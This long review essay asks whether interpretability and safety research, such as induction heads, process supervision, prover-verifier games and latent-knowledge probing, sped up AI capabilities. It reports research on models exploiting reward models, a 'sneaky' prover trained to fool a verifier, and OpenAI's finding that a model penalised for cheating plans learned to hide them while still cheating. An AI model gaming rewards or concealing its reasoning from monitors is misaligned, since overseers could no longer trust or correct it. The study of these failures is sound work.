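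*Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) used two small tests to find out what state space models lacked, and cited Olsson and colleagues as the inspiration. In the induction-head test, a special token appears in a sequence of 30 tokens and again at the end, and the model must output the token that followed it the first time. In associative recall, the model reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" and then "a", and must answer "2". Two existing designs, S4D and Gated State Spaces (GSS), did badly on at least one test.

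The new layer, H3, combines two state space models with multiplication:

output = Q × SSM_diagonal(SSM_shift(K) × V)

Q, K and V are versions of the input, as in attention. The shift part holds the last few tokens, and the diagonal part can hold something for the rest of the text. Suppose the text contains "a 3" and later "a" again. When "3" arrives, the shift part supplies the previous token, "a", and the first multiplication stores "3" in the diagonal part. When "a" returns, the second multiplication outputs "3". The shift part works much like the earlier of the two heads in an induction circuit. Fu and colleagues, following Olsson and colleagues, sketch how attention could solve the task and note that the first attention layer would approximate a shift.

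They then trained models of about 125 million parameters on web text and measured perplexity. A perplexity of 20 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

| Layer | Induction-head test | Associative recall | Perplexity | Perplexity with two attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4D | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 | – |
| GSS | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 | 19.8 |
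| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Attention (transformer) | 100% | 100% | 20.6 | – |

H3 closed most of the gap to the transformer, which suggests that recall was a large part of what state space models lacked. The tests were not a precise guide, though, since S4D beat GSS on both but had worse perplexity.

The last column matters more for what came later. A hybrid of H3 with two attention layers beat the transformer by a full point. But a hybrid with GSS did nearly as well, although GSS had almost failed the induction-head test. On their own, H3 and GSS were 3.0 points apart, but with two attention layers the gap was only 0.2. The attention layers apparently supplied most of what the designers had learned from the recall tests to build into H3.

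### Hyena, and a flaw in the tests

*Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023) generalised H3. Hyena can alternate any number of convolutions and multiplications, where H3 uses two of each, and it generates the convolutions' weights with a small neural network. Compute still grows as n log n, where n is the sequence length. Poli and colleagues based their tests on interpretability research and made them much harder. On associative recall with sequences of 131,000 tokens, Hyena scored 97.2% and H3 scored 0.6%.

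On ordinary text, a Hyena model with 355 million parameters reached a perplexity of 9.2 after 15 billion tokens, and a transformer of the same size reached 9.1. By the paper's figures, Hyena used about 3.93 × 10^19 operations and the transformer about 4.77 × 10^19. Hyena therefore used 18% fewer, which Poli and colleagues give as 20%. Hyena was twice as fast as a highly optimised version of attention on sequences of about 8,000 tokens and 100 times as fast at 64,000.

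Ten months later, a group that included several of the same researchers found that these results had been too optimistic. In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) trained 17 models under the same conditions and used a stronger transformer for comparison. At about 360 million parameters, attention had a perplexity of 9.44, Hyena 10.07 and H3 10.38. On average, 6.4% of tokens accounted for 82% of the gap between attention and the alternatives. Each of these tokens completed a pair that had appeared earlier in the text but was rare in training. On these tokens, an attention model with 70 million parameters did better than a Hyena model 20 times its size.

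A design could pass the recall tests and still be poor at recall, because the tests had only one question per sequence, at a fixed place, and few possible tokens. In real text, a model has to recall many things at unpredictable distances from a large vocabulary. Arora and colleagues proposed a harder test with several questions per sequence, and found that adding an operation such as sparse attention to fewer than 10% of layers was enough to beat the transformer.

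### What Mamba kept

*Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) introduced the design that made state space models a serious option for language. Dao had also worked on H3 and Hyena. Mamba's basic block merges the H3 block with the ordinary network layer that usually follows it, and replaces H3's first multiplication with a simpler function. Gu and Dao kept the induction-head test, training a two-layer Mamba on sequences of 256 tokens. The model then solved the task perfectly on sequences of more than a million tokens. No other method they tried worked beyond twice the training length.

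But Mamba's main improvement was new. H3's state space matrices are the same for every token, while some of Mamba's depend on the current token, so the model can store an important name and ignore filler. Gu and Dao call this selection. It rules out H3's n log n convolution shortcut, so they replaced that with an algorithm whose compute grows in proportion to n.

Their comparisons at about 350 million parameters separate the effect of selection from that of the Mamba block. An H3 block without selection had a perplexity of 10.30. Adding selection reduced it to 8.95, and then switching to the Mamba block reduced it to 8.69. Selection therefore accounts for 1.35 of the 1.61 points. Without selection, the Mamba block had a perplexity of 10.54, slightly worse than the H3 block's.

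Gu and Dao say that induction heads helped to motivate selection. They also show that selection generalises the gates of older recurrent networks, and their other motivating test, selective copying, existed under another name by 2019. Mamba took the outline of its block and a test from H3, but most of its measured advantage came from selection, which has older origins.

### Hybrids in 2025 and 2026

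Most of the descendants now in use are hybrids. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes a family of models built mainly from Mamba-2 layers (a later version of Mamba) and mixture-of-experts layers, which run only part of the network for each token, with a few attention layers. NVIDIA scaled the design to 550 billion parameters in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) and kept it in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), released in October. Others have built on these models. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes a version of the 120-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Super trained further on Welsh and British material.

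Alibaba's Qwen models and Moonshot's Kimi Linear combine ordinary attention with linear attention. Ordinary attention computes a separate exponential for each pair of tokens. Linear attention replaces that exponential with a product of one function of the query and one function of the key, so the model can add up the keys and values as it reads, without going back over them. In Qwen3-Next, three layers in four use a variant called Gated DeltaNet, according to *Qwen3-Next employs hybrid attention for long context inputs*. Marie (2026), in *Qwen3.5 Medium Models*, gives the same share for three Qwen3.5 models, and *Qwen3.5*, a Hugging Face article, describes a similar mixture in the 397-billion-parameter version. *FG²-GDN* (2026) reports the same three-to-one ratio for Kimi Linear.

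Nathan Lambert (2026), who writes the newsletter Interconnects, described hybrids as a trend that seemed to be "getting adopted everywhere at once", though he noted that Kimi Linear was a smaller release than Moonshot's flagship. The leading American companies publish little about the architecture of their best models, so outsiders cannot tell how far the trend extends.

These families draw on H3 to different degrees. Nemotron descends from it most clearly, through Mamba. Gated DeltaNet belongs to a line of linear-attention research that began by 2020, two years before Olsson and colleagues' paper, although its developers presented it as an improvement on Mamba-2. Raschka draws a similar distinction in *Beyond Standard LLMs*, where he sees Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear as transformers with state space components, and IBM's Granite 4.0 and NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 2 as state space models with transformer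 components.

All of these models keep some attention, and *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) suggests why. In the hybrids it examined, attention looked up information from earlier in the text, while the linear layers helped determine what to look up. Developers have thus solved the recall problem mostly by keeping attention, which H3 and Hyena had tried to replace.

### What people said in 2023

H3 started much of the debate about publishing interpretability research. Lawrence Chan recalled that safety researchers on Twitter had worried about it, which was one reason he and Hobbhahn wrote their post on the subject. Another 2023 forum post, *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, presented H3 as a "real world example" of a danger that had until then been mostly theoretical. The post said that H3 and Hyena would probably not bring powerful AI much closer, and that this type of architecture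 was unlikely to become the state of the art. But it cited H3 as evidence that better understanding of AI systems leads to capability advances as well as safety.

The forecast was right about H3 and Hyena themselves, neither of which became a standard part of large models. But it looks wrong if "this type of architecture" includes any model that replaces most of its attention with a running summary that needs less computation, since NVIDIA and Alibaba have both built major models that way. The author's general warning has held up better than the reassurance about this particular case.

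Chan replied that earlier capability papers had also credited interpretability, but that, as far as he knew, none of these advances had contributed to state-of-the-art models or "persisted with scaling". He cited the Bitter Lesson, the AI researcher Rich Sutton's argument that simple methods which benefit from more computing eventually beat designs that build in human knowledge. He did not conclude that everyone should publish everything, because a single lasting advance could have a very large effect.

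Chan was describing the record up to 2023, and H3 gives no reason to think he was wrong about it. His remark has been a poorer guide to what came later, since a relative of H3 is now used in a model with 550 billion parameters, about 200 times the size of the largest H3 hybrid. This counts against him only to the extent that Mamba came from interpretability, and the measurements above suggest that the share was small.

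Dan Hendrycks made a narrower claim. He could not name a state-of-the-art model whose gain in accuracy came from interpretability research, and he thought the field looked reliably beneficial. The hybrids do little to refute the claim about accuracy. NVIDIA credits the Mamba-2 layers in Nemotron 3 with keeping computation and memory constant as the text gets longer, and the mixture-of-experts layers with higher accuracy for a given amount of computing. But Hendrycks's own list of general capabilities included efficiency and scalability, which the Mamba-2 layers improve, so his remark about accuracy left out the most likely kind of gain. Using less computation and memory also makes longer texts practical, and Nemotron 3 Super can take in up to a million tokens.

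One commenter under the forum post suggested predicting such effects from how general the research is. The commenter argued that most uses of general knowledge, such as Anthropic's findings about transformers, will be for capabilities, because capability problems are easier than alignment problems and more people work on them. Research aimed at a model's values should therefore have fewer capability side effects. Another commenter objected that targeted research is less likely to help with problems nobody knew about. The induction-heads paper fits the first commenter's rule, but that commenter proposed the rule after seeing the outcome.

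### What the induction-heads paper added

Associative recall is much older than Fu and colleagues' paper. Arora and colleagues trace it to work on memory in neural networks from 1969 and to the Hopfield network of 1982, which was designed to retrieve stored patterns. In *Neural Turing Machines* (2014), Graves, Wayne and Danihelka used it to test a network with an external memory. In their version, as *Implementing Neural Turing Machines* (2018) describes it, the network reads a series of items, receives one of them again, and has to output the item that came next. An induction head completes the same pattern. Fu and colleagues credit the task to a 2016 paper on recurrent networks.

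Olsson and colleagues added evidence that the skill mattered by linking it to most of in-context learning, which gave designers of new layers a reason to start with it. Designers have many small tasks to choose from, and before 2022 there was little reason to think this one was especially important for language. Zoology later supported the choice by finding that recall explained most of the remaining gap on real text. Olsson and colleagues also described how transformers perform the task in two steps, and H3 divides the work similarly. Fu and colleagues named other sources for the design too, including linear attention and the gates of older recurrent networks, so the similarity may come partly from those.

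State space models, fast convolutions, gating and hybrids with attention all existed before H3. State space models were several points behind transformers in perplexity, so their developers already had good reason to look for what was missing. Someone comparing the two on standard memory tasks would probably have soon identified recall as the missing ability. The induction heads paper seems to have made that search shorter and more focused.

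Christopher Potts is less cautious. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, he writes that the discovery of induction heads led to better state space models, naming H3 and the later BASED. He argues more broadly that all major innovations in AI come from extensive analysis of how networks learn and behave, and gives the study of attention as one example. He also answers the Bitter Lesson with the example of position encoding. Early transformers encoded each token's absolute position in the text. Researchers studied the limits of this method and developed better ones, which helped make today's very long inputs possible. More computing would not have fixed the old method, and the new ones did not build in human knowledge about language.

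This is a good reply to the view that analysis never leads to lasting improvements. Even in the discussion under the forum post, someone conceded a similar point by listing position encodings, skip connections and layer normalisation as additions to neural networks that had survived scaling. Still, if capability researchers study attention for their own purposes, they may well find what a safety researcher decides not to publish.

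Potts also thinks that interpretability has not yet come close to making AI safer, and he could not point to a success story. So an advocate of the field and a critic who commented on the forum post agree that its uses for capabilities have so far been easier to find than its uses for alignment. For an author deciding whether to publish, this matters as much as the size of the side effect, because even a small side effect needs a benefit to outweigh it.

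### The five questions applied to induction heads

Nobody in the discussion under the forum post cited a warning from before December 2022 that work on induction heads would help people design alternatives to attention. People had worried about interpretability in general, but that worry is too broad to count as a forecast of this effect, so H3 was a small miss. A specific forecast was possible, because researchers were already looking for replacements for attention that needed less compute in March 2022, and a paper explaining what attention contributes was of obvious interest to them. Neel Nanda, who later counted H3 as a direct effect, was one of the paper's lead authors.

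The paper had its effect mostly by motivating later work. It suggested a test that influenced H3, which in turn influenced Mamba. At each step the designers added ideas from elsewhere, so the connection to the paper weakened as the models became more important.

H3 appeared less than ten months after the induction-heads paper, and Mamba after 21 months. Nemotron 3 followed in December 2025, three years and nine months after the paper. Chan and Hendrycks made their judgments long before Nemotron 3, when the only visible results were small research models.

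The gain was mainly in speed and memory. Fu and colleagues' hybrid generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a transformer of similar size, and Mamba about five times as fast. The larger figures for recent models reflect several changes at once. Qwen3-Next is reportedly more than ten times as fast as a comparable model on texts above 32,000 tokens, but it also activates only 3 billion of its 80 billion parameters. Raschka, in *hybrid attention*, makes the same point about Ling 2.5, whose developers report that the whole system is 3.5 times as fast as Kimi K2.

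Most of this work, including today's hybrids, would probably have happened without the induction-heads paper by Olsson and colleagues, though no experiment has measured the paper's effect. Without it, H3 might have come some months later or taken a different form, and Mamba might have lacked one of its tests. But linear attention was developing separately, and the rising cost of processing long texts gave companies a strong reason to use whatever worked.

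## Step-by-step checking and the training of reasoning models

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI wanted AI systems to reason in ways that people approve of. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, they reported that checking each step of a solution also led to more correct answers in mathematics. Unlike Olsson and colleagues, they announced this capability gain themselves, and they counted it in the method's favour. Models that reason at length arrived a little over a year later. But when the Chinese company DeepSeek explained how it had trained one, it reported success with rewarding correct answers, not with rewarding individual steps.

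### Rewarding answers and rewarding steps

Language models solve more maths problems if they write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before answering. A developer can then judge the final answer, which researchers call outcome supervision, or judge every step, which they call process supervision. Suppose a 64-litre tank contains 16 litres and the problem asks what percentage of it is full:

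| | Solution A | Solution B |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | The share is 16/64. | The share is 16/64. |
| Step 2 | Cross out both 6s, which leaves 1/4. | Divide both numbers by 16, which leaves 1/4. |
| Step 3 | 1/4 is 25%. | 1/4 is 20%. |
| Reward for the answer | 1 | 0 |
| First wrong step | Step 2 | Step 3 |

Solution A reaches the right answer by luck, because crossing out digits is not a valid way to simplify a fraction. Outcome supervision rewards it, so a model could learn this method and use it on 26/63, where it fails. Solution B gets no reward, although only its last step is wrong. Process supervision finds the mistake in both solutions.

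Outcome supervision takes much less work, because a program can compare an answer with the answer key. For code, the program can run tests and give a reward of 1 if they all pass. Most developers who train models this way don't use a learned reward model, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Process supervision needs a person, or a model trained on people's judgments, to read the solution.

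The safety argument for the extra expense applies to tasks with higher stakes than fractions problems. If developers train an AI system to run a business by rewarding it only for profit, they may also reward fraud that they fail to notice. Lightman and colleagues argued that process supervision is inherently safer because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse, while an outcome is only a proxy for good behaviour. They warned that, in the worst case, a model could learn to exploit the proxy. They also expected step-by-step training to produce reasoning that is easier to follow.

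They took the argument partly from Stuhlmüller and Byun, who had made it in 2022 at the research organisation Ought. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind had tested the two methods on grade-school maths the same year. Process supervision led to fewer right answers with wrong reasoning, but about the same share of right answers overall. At that point, a reader would have had little reason to expect a capability side effect.

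### What Lightman and colleagues found

Lightman and colleagues used harder problems and far more human feedback. A version of GPT-4 wrote solutions, one step per line, to competition problems from the MATH dataset. Labelers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, and for most of the project they stopped at the first negative step. They knew the correct final answer but did not have a reference solution. Before starting, they had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

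Labeling a solution with an obvious mistake reveals little, so the researchers mostly chose solutions with wrong answers that their current reward model had rated highly. In a smaller experiment, they estimated that this kind of selection made each label about as useful as 2.6 ordinary ones.

They used the labels to train a step reward model (usually called a process reward model). It estimates the probability p that each step is correct and multiplies these estimates:

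score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If the model gave the steps of solution A probabilities of 0.99, 0.05 and 0.98, the score would be about 0.05. A correct solution with 0.99, 0.97 and 0.98 would score 0.94. A single step with a low probability therefore gives the whole solution a low score, whatever its final answer.

For the main test, the researchers set aside 500 MATH problems and had the generator, the model that writes solutions, produce 1,860 for each. The step reward model picked the solution with the highest score, and a program checked its answer. They compared it with a reward model trained only on whether answers were right, and with a majority vote, which takes the most common answer. They also tried all three methods on recent exams that the generator could not have seen in training, with 100 solutions per problem:

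| Test | Problems | Step reward model | Outcome reward model | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 500 | 78.2% | 72.4% | 69.6% |
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |

The step reward model scored highest on every test, though the exams are short and its lead on the AMC competitions was three or four problems. On MATH, its lead grew as it had more solutions to choose from.

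However, the two reward models had learned from different solutions, so the type of feedback was not the only difference between them. To isolate its effect, Lightman and colleagues trained smaller models on identical solutions, using the large step reward model in place of human labelers. Models trained on step labels did better at every amount of data. Outcome supervision did worse partly because some solutions reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. Labels from the large model on whether a whole solution was right were better training data than a check of the final answer.

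### A negative alignment tax

RLHF had at first carried an alignment tax, but Lightman and colleagues wrote that process supervision has a negative one, meaning that it improves both safety and performance. They thought this could lead more developers to adopt it. In its announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), OpenAI said that the tax was negative "at least in the math domain" and that nobody knew how far the results would generalise.

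A negative alignment tax is the capabilities externality that Hendrycks and Mazeika had warned about a year earlier. They wanted safety researchers to avoid such capability gains, while OpenAI hoped its gain would persuade other developers to use a safer method. Both positions are reasonable. If the method makes models much safer, wide adoption may be worth some acceleration in capabilities, so the decision depends on the strength of the evidence for safety.

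The evidence for the safety claim was thin. A commenter on a LessWrong thread with the same title as the announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, pointed out that the experiments measured capabilities and supported the safety claim only by analogy. Lightman and colleagues could not test whether a model trained on step rewards would be more honest or less inclined to exploit its reward, because they never trained the generator on those rewards. They deliberately left out reinforcement learning, which they called a natural next step.

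This omission also limits what readers can predict about capabilities from the paper. Choosing the best of 1,860 finished solutions requires a reward model that is usually right. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained can learn to exploit the reward model's consistent mistakes, as OpenAI's early summarising models did, so a reward model that is good at choosing solutions can still be bad for training.

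### What OpenAI and DeepSeek disclosed

OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. The company said that large-scale reinforcement learning had taught the model to use its chain of thought productively, and that results improved with more training and more time to think. On the AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each.

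OpenAI did not say whether the training had rewarded answers, steps or both. The *GPT-5* system card, from the following year, is no more specific and describes the company's reasoning models as "trained to reason through reinforcement learning". One result in the o1 announcement resembles the 2023 experiment. A majority vote among 64 answers raised the AIME score to 83%, and a learned scoring function that chose among 1,000 answers raised it to 93%. But OpenAI did not say whether that function scored individual steps.

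Lightman, Kosaraju, Karl Cobbe and Ilya Sutskever worked on the 2023 paper, and OpenAI later listed all four among the 21 foundational contributors to o1. They probably used what they had learned about judging mathematical reasoning when they worked on o1, but the overlap doesn't establish that OpenAI trained o1 with step rewards.

DeepSeek was much more open when it released R1 in January 2025. It trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, by rewarding correct final answers and a required format, with no learned reward model for reasoning. The model's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training.

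DeepSeek's researchers listed step rewards among their unsuccessful attempts and gave several reasons. Individual steps in general reasoning are hard to define and hard to check for correctness, since automatic labels were not good enough and human labels are too slow to collect at scale. A model trained against a learned step reward model will also find ways to exploit it. The researchers acknowledged that a step reward model is good at ranking finished answers, but thought the benefit too small to justify the extra computing in large-scale training.

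The DeepSeek report is therefore consistent with Lightman and colleagues' measurements. They found that training a model on step labels makes it better at evaluating finished solutions, and DeepSeek agreed. DeepSeek's negative result concerns reinforcement learning, which the OpenAI paper did not cover. This is only one company's experience, and someone with better step labels might have succeeded.

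Research since then mostly supports DeepSeek's account of the difficulties. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, report that most reinforcement learning for reasoning still relies on outcome rewards and that step scores are often noisy. *VeriGate* (2026) warns against using step reward models as the main source of reward, because the model being trained can exploit the reward model's systematic errors without reasoning any better. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) calls human step labels reliable but expensive, and notes that recent benchmarks show locating the first error in a solution is still difficult.

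These groups nevertheless want to keep step rewards in some form, because outcome rewards discard information. A solution with nineteen good steps and one bad one gets the same outcome reward as a solution that is wrong throughout. One compromise, in *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025), adds part of the final reward to each step's own score, so a step that looks good and leads to a correct answer earns more than one that looks good but leads to a wrong answer.

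### Does rewarding the reasoning make it safer?

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between languages. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward for staying in one language and reported that this slightly lowered performance. The alignment tax on readability was therefore positive in this case, though small.

OpenAI's researchers have also become more cautious about rewarding a chain of thought directly. In March 2025, Bowen Baker, a co-author of the 2023 paper, and several colleagues reported on a model that sometimes cheated on coding tasks and wrote out its plans to cheat in its chain of thought. When they penalised it for these thoughts, it cheated somewhat less at first. With more training, it learned to leave out the plans but still cheat. The researchers advised developers not to put strong training pressure on the chain of thought, so that people can keep using it to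 monitor models.

The experiment does not refute the earlier safety case, because Baker and colleagues penalized bad intentions, whereas the labelers in 2023 marked mathematical mistakes. But the earlier case assumes that if people endorse a model's written steps, they would also endorse its actual reasoning. The experiment showed that training can produce a model for which this is false.

### Grading proofs and open-ended answers

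Outcome rewards need answers that a program can check. Proofs, essays and medical opinions have no final number to compare with an answer key. Even when there is a key, a model may reach the correct answer by luck. *PRIME* (2026) tests whether models that grade solutions in mathematics and engineering accept a solution only when both the answer and the derivation are right. Process supervision had a similar purpose, so it could matter more for tasks where checking the final answer is impossible or insufficient than it did for R1.

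In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants write proofs. In the Sequoia Capital interview *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Alexander Wei, Sheryl Hsu and Noam Brown said they had used general-purpose reinforcement learning on tasks that are hard to verify. Wei described progress on such tasks as the early sign that had excited them. The interviewees did not explain where the rewards came from. For the official result, three former olympiad medalists graded each proof.

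Wei called the style of the proofs "a little atrocious" and said the team had not tried very hard to make them readable. Brown said they could have asked ChatGPT to rewrite the proofs more clearly, and that the rewritten versions were still correct. At least for this model, then, the capability did not depend on the readable reasoning that process supervision was supposed to produce.

In November 2025, DeepSeek explained its own approach, which it used in a model called DeepSeekMath-V2. Its researchers trained one model to grade proofs and point out their flaws, and another to check that those flaws were real. They then used the grader's scores to train a model to write proofs, and that model also reached gold-medal level on the 2025 olympiad problems. The grader evaluates the reasoning, as a step reward model does, but it scores the proof as a whole. In this respect, the 2023 paper's general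 idea of checking the reasoning has done better than its method of scoring each step.

### Prover-verifier games

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model to grade another model's solutions. They were working at OpenAI on how to oversee AI systems more capable than people, and wanted to keep solutions legible, meaning easy for a person to check.

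OpenAI trained a GPT-4 model on grade-school maths, rewarding it only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge each solution, made nearly twice as many errors as they had on less optimised solutions, according to the company's summary, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

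The proposed remedy is a game between a large model, the prover, and a small one, the verifier, which had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. The small model stands in for a person who must judge the work of a more capable system. Each round has two parts:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from the provers of earlier rounds.
2. The prover receives a problem and an instruction to be either helpful or sneaky. A helpful prover should write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and a sneaky prover should write incorrect solutions that convince it.

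Let V′ be the verifier's score for a solution minus its average score for the other attempts at the same problem in the same role. The prover's reward is then:

- V′ > 0 and the solution fits the role: +V′
- V′ > 0 and the solution does not fit the role: −V′
- V′ ≤ 0: −1

A helpful prover therefore gets −1 for a correct solution that the verifier scores as less convincing than average. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first. With that reward, the sneaky prover did not become consistently harder to train against, and they preferred the reward described above.

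The sneaky prover exists to expose the verifier's weaknesses. In one problem from OpenAI's summary, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover calculated Shawna's age correctly but then wrote that 9 × 5 is 36. By the third round, its arithmetic was right, but it had multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, which made the father 75. The verifier trains on such solutions before the next round, so the same trick stops working.

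Over successive rounds, the verifiers became harder to fool, and the contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly. By the end, its solutions were as legible as the starting model's and substantially more accurate, but the accuracy gain was only half that of training for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues called this shortfall a legibility tax. They added that their result might be too pessimistic, because they had used the same text as both the model's working and its explanation. They suggested letting one model solve the problem freely and training another to rewrite the solution. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) reports that a version of this idea removes the tax.

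The verifier's size also mattered. Training became unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust from round to round, and the resulting solutions were accurate but hard to read. The researchers could not rule out poor settings as the cause.

One of their side experiments is more relevant to capabilities than the main result. They dropped the roles and rewarded a prover only for convincing the verifier, which is how RLHF normally uses a reward model. The prover eventually found ways to score highly with wrong answers. They added those answers to the verifier's training data and started again, and in later rounds the prover generally took longer to find an exploit. A developer could use this procedure to build a reward model that withstands more training. However, the procedure showed little sign of making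 solutions easier for people to judge.

Kirchner and colleagues did not discuss this as a possible capability side effect. They hoped to extend their method to harder mathematics, coding and "fuzzier domains such as human preference data", but presented that as a way to make answers legible. Their verifier also had to be trained on problems with known answers, so it could not by itself provide rewards where no answer key exists.

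### The "universal verifier" reports

On 4 August 2025, three days before OpenAI released GPT-5, the technology news site The Information published *Why ‘Universal Verifiers’ Are OpenAI's Secret Weapon*, by Stephanie Palazzolo and Rocket Drew. Later talk of a universal verifier traces back to this report. It begins with the problem that reinforcement learning works best when researchers can quickly check answers. A passage that a forum user copied from the report describes a language model that grades another model's answers and researches them using various sources. The technical details were not yet clear, according to the same passage.

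The connection between this system and the prover-verifier paper is an inference. In both, one model grades another, but this is also true of RLHF and many other older methods. The copied passage mentions no sneaky prover and no attempt to make answers legible. The verifier it describes can look things up, while Kirchner and colleagues deliberately made theirs much weaker than the prover. Forum readers who saw the passage guessed different methods, including ordinary grading by a language model and a form of debate between models.

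Weights & Biases' *Is OpenAI's o1 architecture hidden in plain sight?* had earlier drawn a similar connection, speculating that prover-verifier games were central to o1, which OpenAI announced two months after the prover-verifier paper. OpenAI may have used the paper's methods in either system. But a company that publishes many papers on grading models will usually have one that resembles its latest product, so the resemblance is weak evidence that it did.

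### The five questions applied to step-by-step checking

Lightman and colleagues had already measured the performance gain from their safety method, so reporting it was hardly a forecast. They did forecast that the gain could encourage developers to adopt process supervision, while cautioning that it might not extend beyond mathematics. They were right about the direction of the effect but at least partly wrong about how it would come about, since R1 learned to reason from outcome rewards. Kirchner and colleagues reported a loss of accuracy and forecast no gain. If OpenAI did build its universal verifier on their work, they failed to predict a capability gain.

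Step labels directly improved selection among solutions, and this effect is well documented. The 2023 paper probably also influenced o1 through the people who worked on both, but what technical ideas carried over, if any, is unknown. The 500 problems that Lightman and colleagues set aside for the paper also became a standard test called MATH-500, which DeepSeek used to evaluate R1.

The direct gain appeared in the paper itself, with no lag. OpenAI announced o1 fifteen months after the paper, and R1 came out almost twenty months after the paper. The universal verifier report came just over a year after the prover-verifier paper.

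On MATH, step labels improved selection by about six percentage points over outcome labels. On the AIME, o1 scored 62 points higher than GPT-4o. The tests are different, but an author estimating the consequences of the 2023 paper from its own table would have had no reason to expect a gain close to o1's, and it is unclear how much of that gain is due to the paper.

The paper probably made little difference to the development of reasoning models. DeepSeek reached a similar level to o1 without step rewards, and using correct answers as a reward is much older than either model. DeepSeek knew from o1 that large-scale reinforcement learning could work, so its success is not a fully independent test. But withholding the paper would not have deprived DeepSeek of that knowledge, because OpenAI's researchers would still have had their results and could still have built o1.

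## Finding what a model knows without labels

Process supervision depends on people who can tell whether a step is right, and for some tasks nobody can. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find, without human labels, a signal inside language models of whether a statement is true. They wanted the signal to remain reliable even when the model's output was false. Soon afterwards, Dan Hendrycks publicly judged that the paper had no general capability side effects. His judgment is unusually easy to check because it concerns a single paper, while most forecasts in this field cover whole research areas.

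### Contrast pairs and the two-part loss

A model trained on internet text can repeat common misconceptions, and one trained on human ratings can learn to write falsehoods that raters miss. But knowing what is true helps with many tasks, so the model may represent it internally either way. The method for finding that representation, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), has four steps:

1. Write each yes-no question twice, for example "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The two texts form a contrast pair.
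2. Run the model on both texts and record its hidden state, a list of numbers that one of its layers computes for the last token.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state, and do the same for "No". Otherwise the most obvious difference within each pair would be the last word.
4. Train a probe, a small function that turns a hidden state into a probability that the text is true. The probe's weights define a direction in the space of hidden states. The language model itself does not change.

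The probe learns without answers, by reducing this loss:

loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min(p(yes), p(no))²

The first term rewards consistency, meaning that the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1. The second rewards confidence, meaning that one of the two probabilities should be close to 0.

| p(yes) | p(no) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
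| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Without the confidence term, a probe could minimize the loss by always outputting 0.5, and without the consistency term it could do so by always outputting 0. The first two rows have the same loss although they contain opposite answers. Training can therefore sort questions into two groups but can't determine which group is "yes". Burns and colleagues scored both possibilities and reported the more accurate one.

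"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) on six models and ten datasets, leaving one model out of the averages because it had been trained on nine of the ten. CCS was right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly gave 62.8%, or 67.2% after correcting for their bias towards particular answers, so CCS beat the stronger baseline by four points. The gain varied widely between models. Accuracy rose from 58.8% to 71.5% on T5 but fell from 64.3% to 62.1% on RoBERTa. A probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%, so a developer who had labels would have little use for CCS.

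A more important test for safety was whether CCS still worked when the model's answers got worse. Putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt reduced the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 80%. But correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the drop may have come from the unusual prompt rather than the wrong answers in it. Burns and colleagues did not test models that were actively lying, because they knew of no suitable test.

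### Hendrycks's judgment and the reply

In the discussion under *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, which appeared in the week of 16 January 2023, Hendrycks wrote that honesty research had so far had no side effects on capabilities. When another commenter objected, he later replied that the "recent paper" by Burns and colleagues was an honesty paper and "does not have general capabilities externalities".

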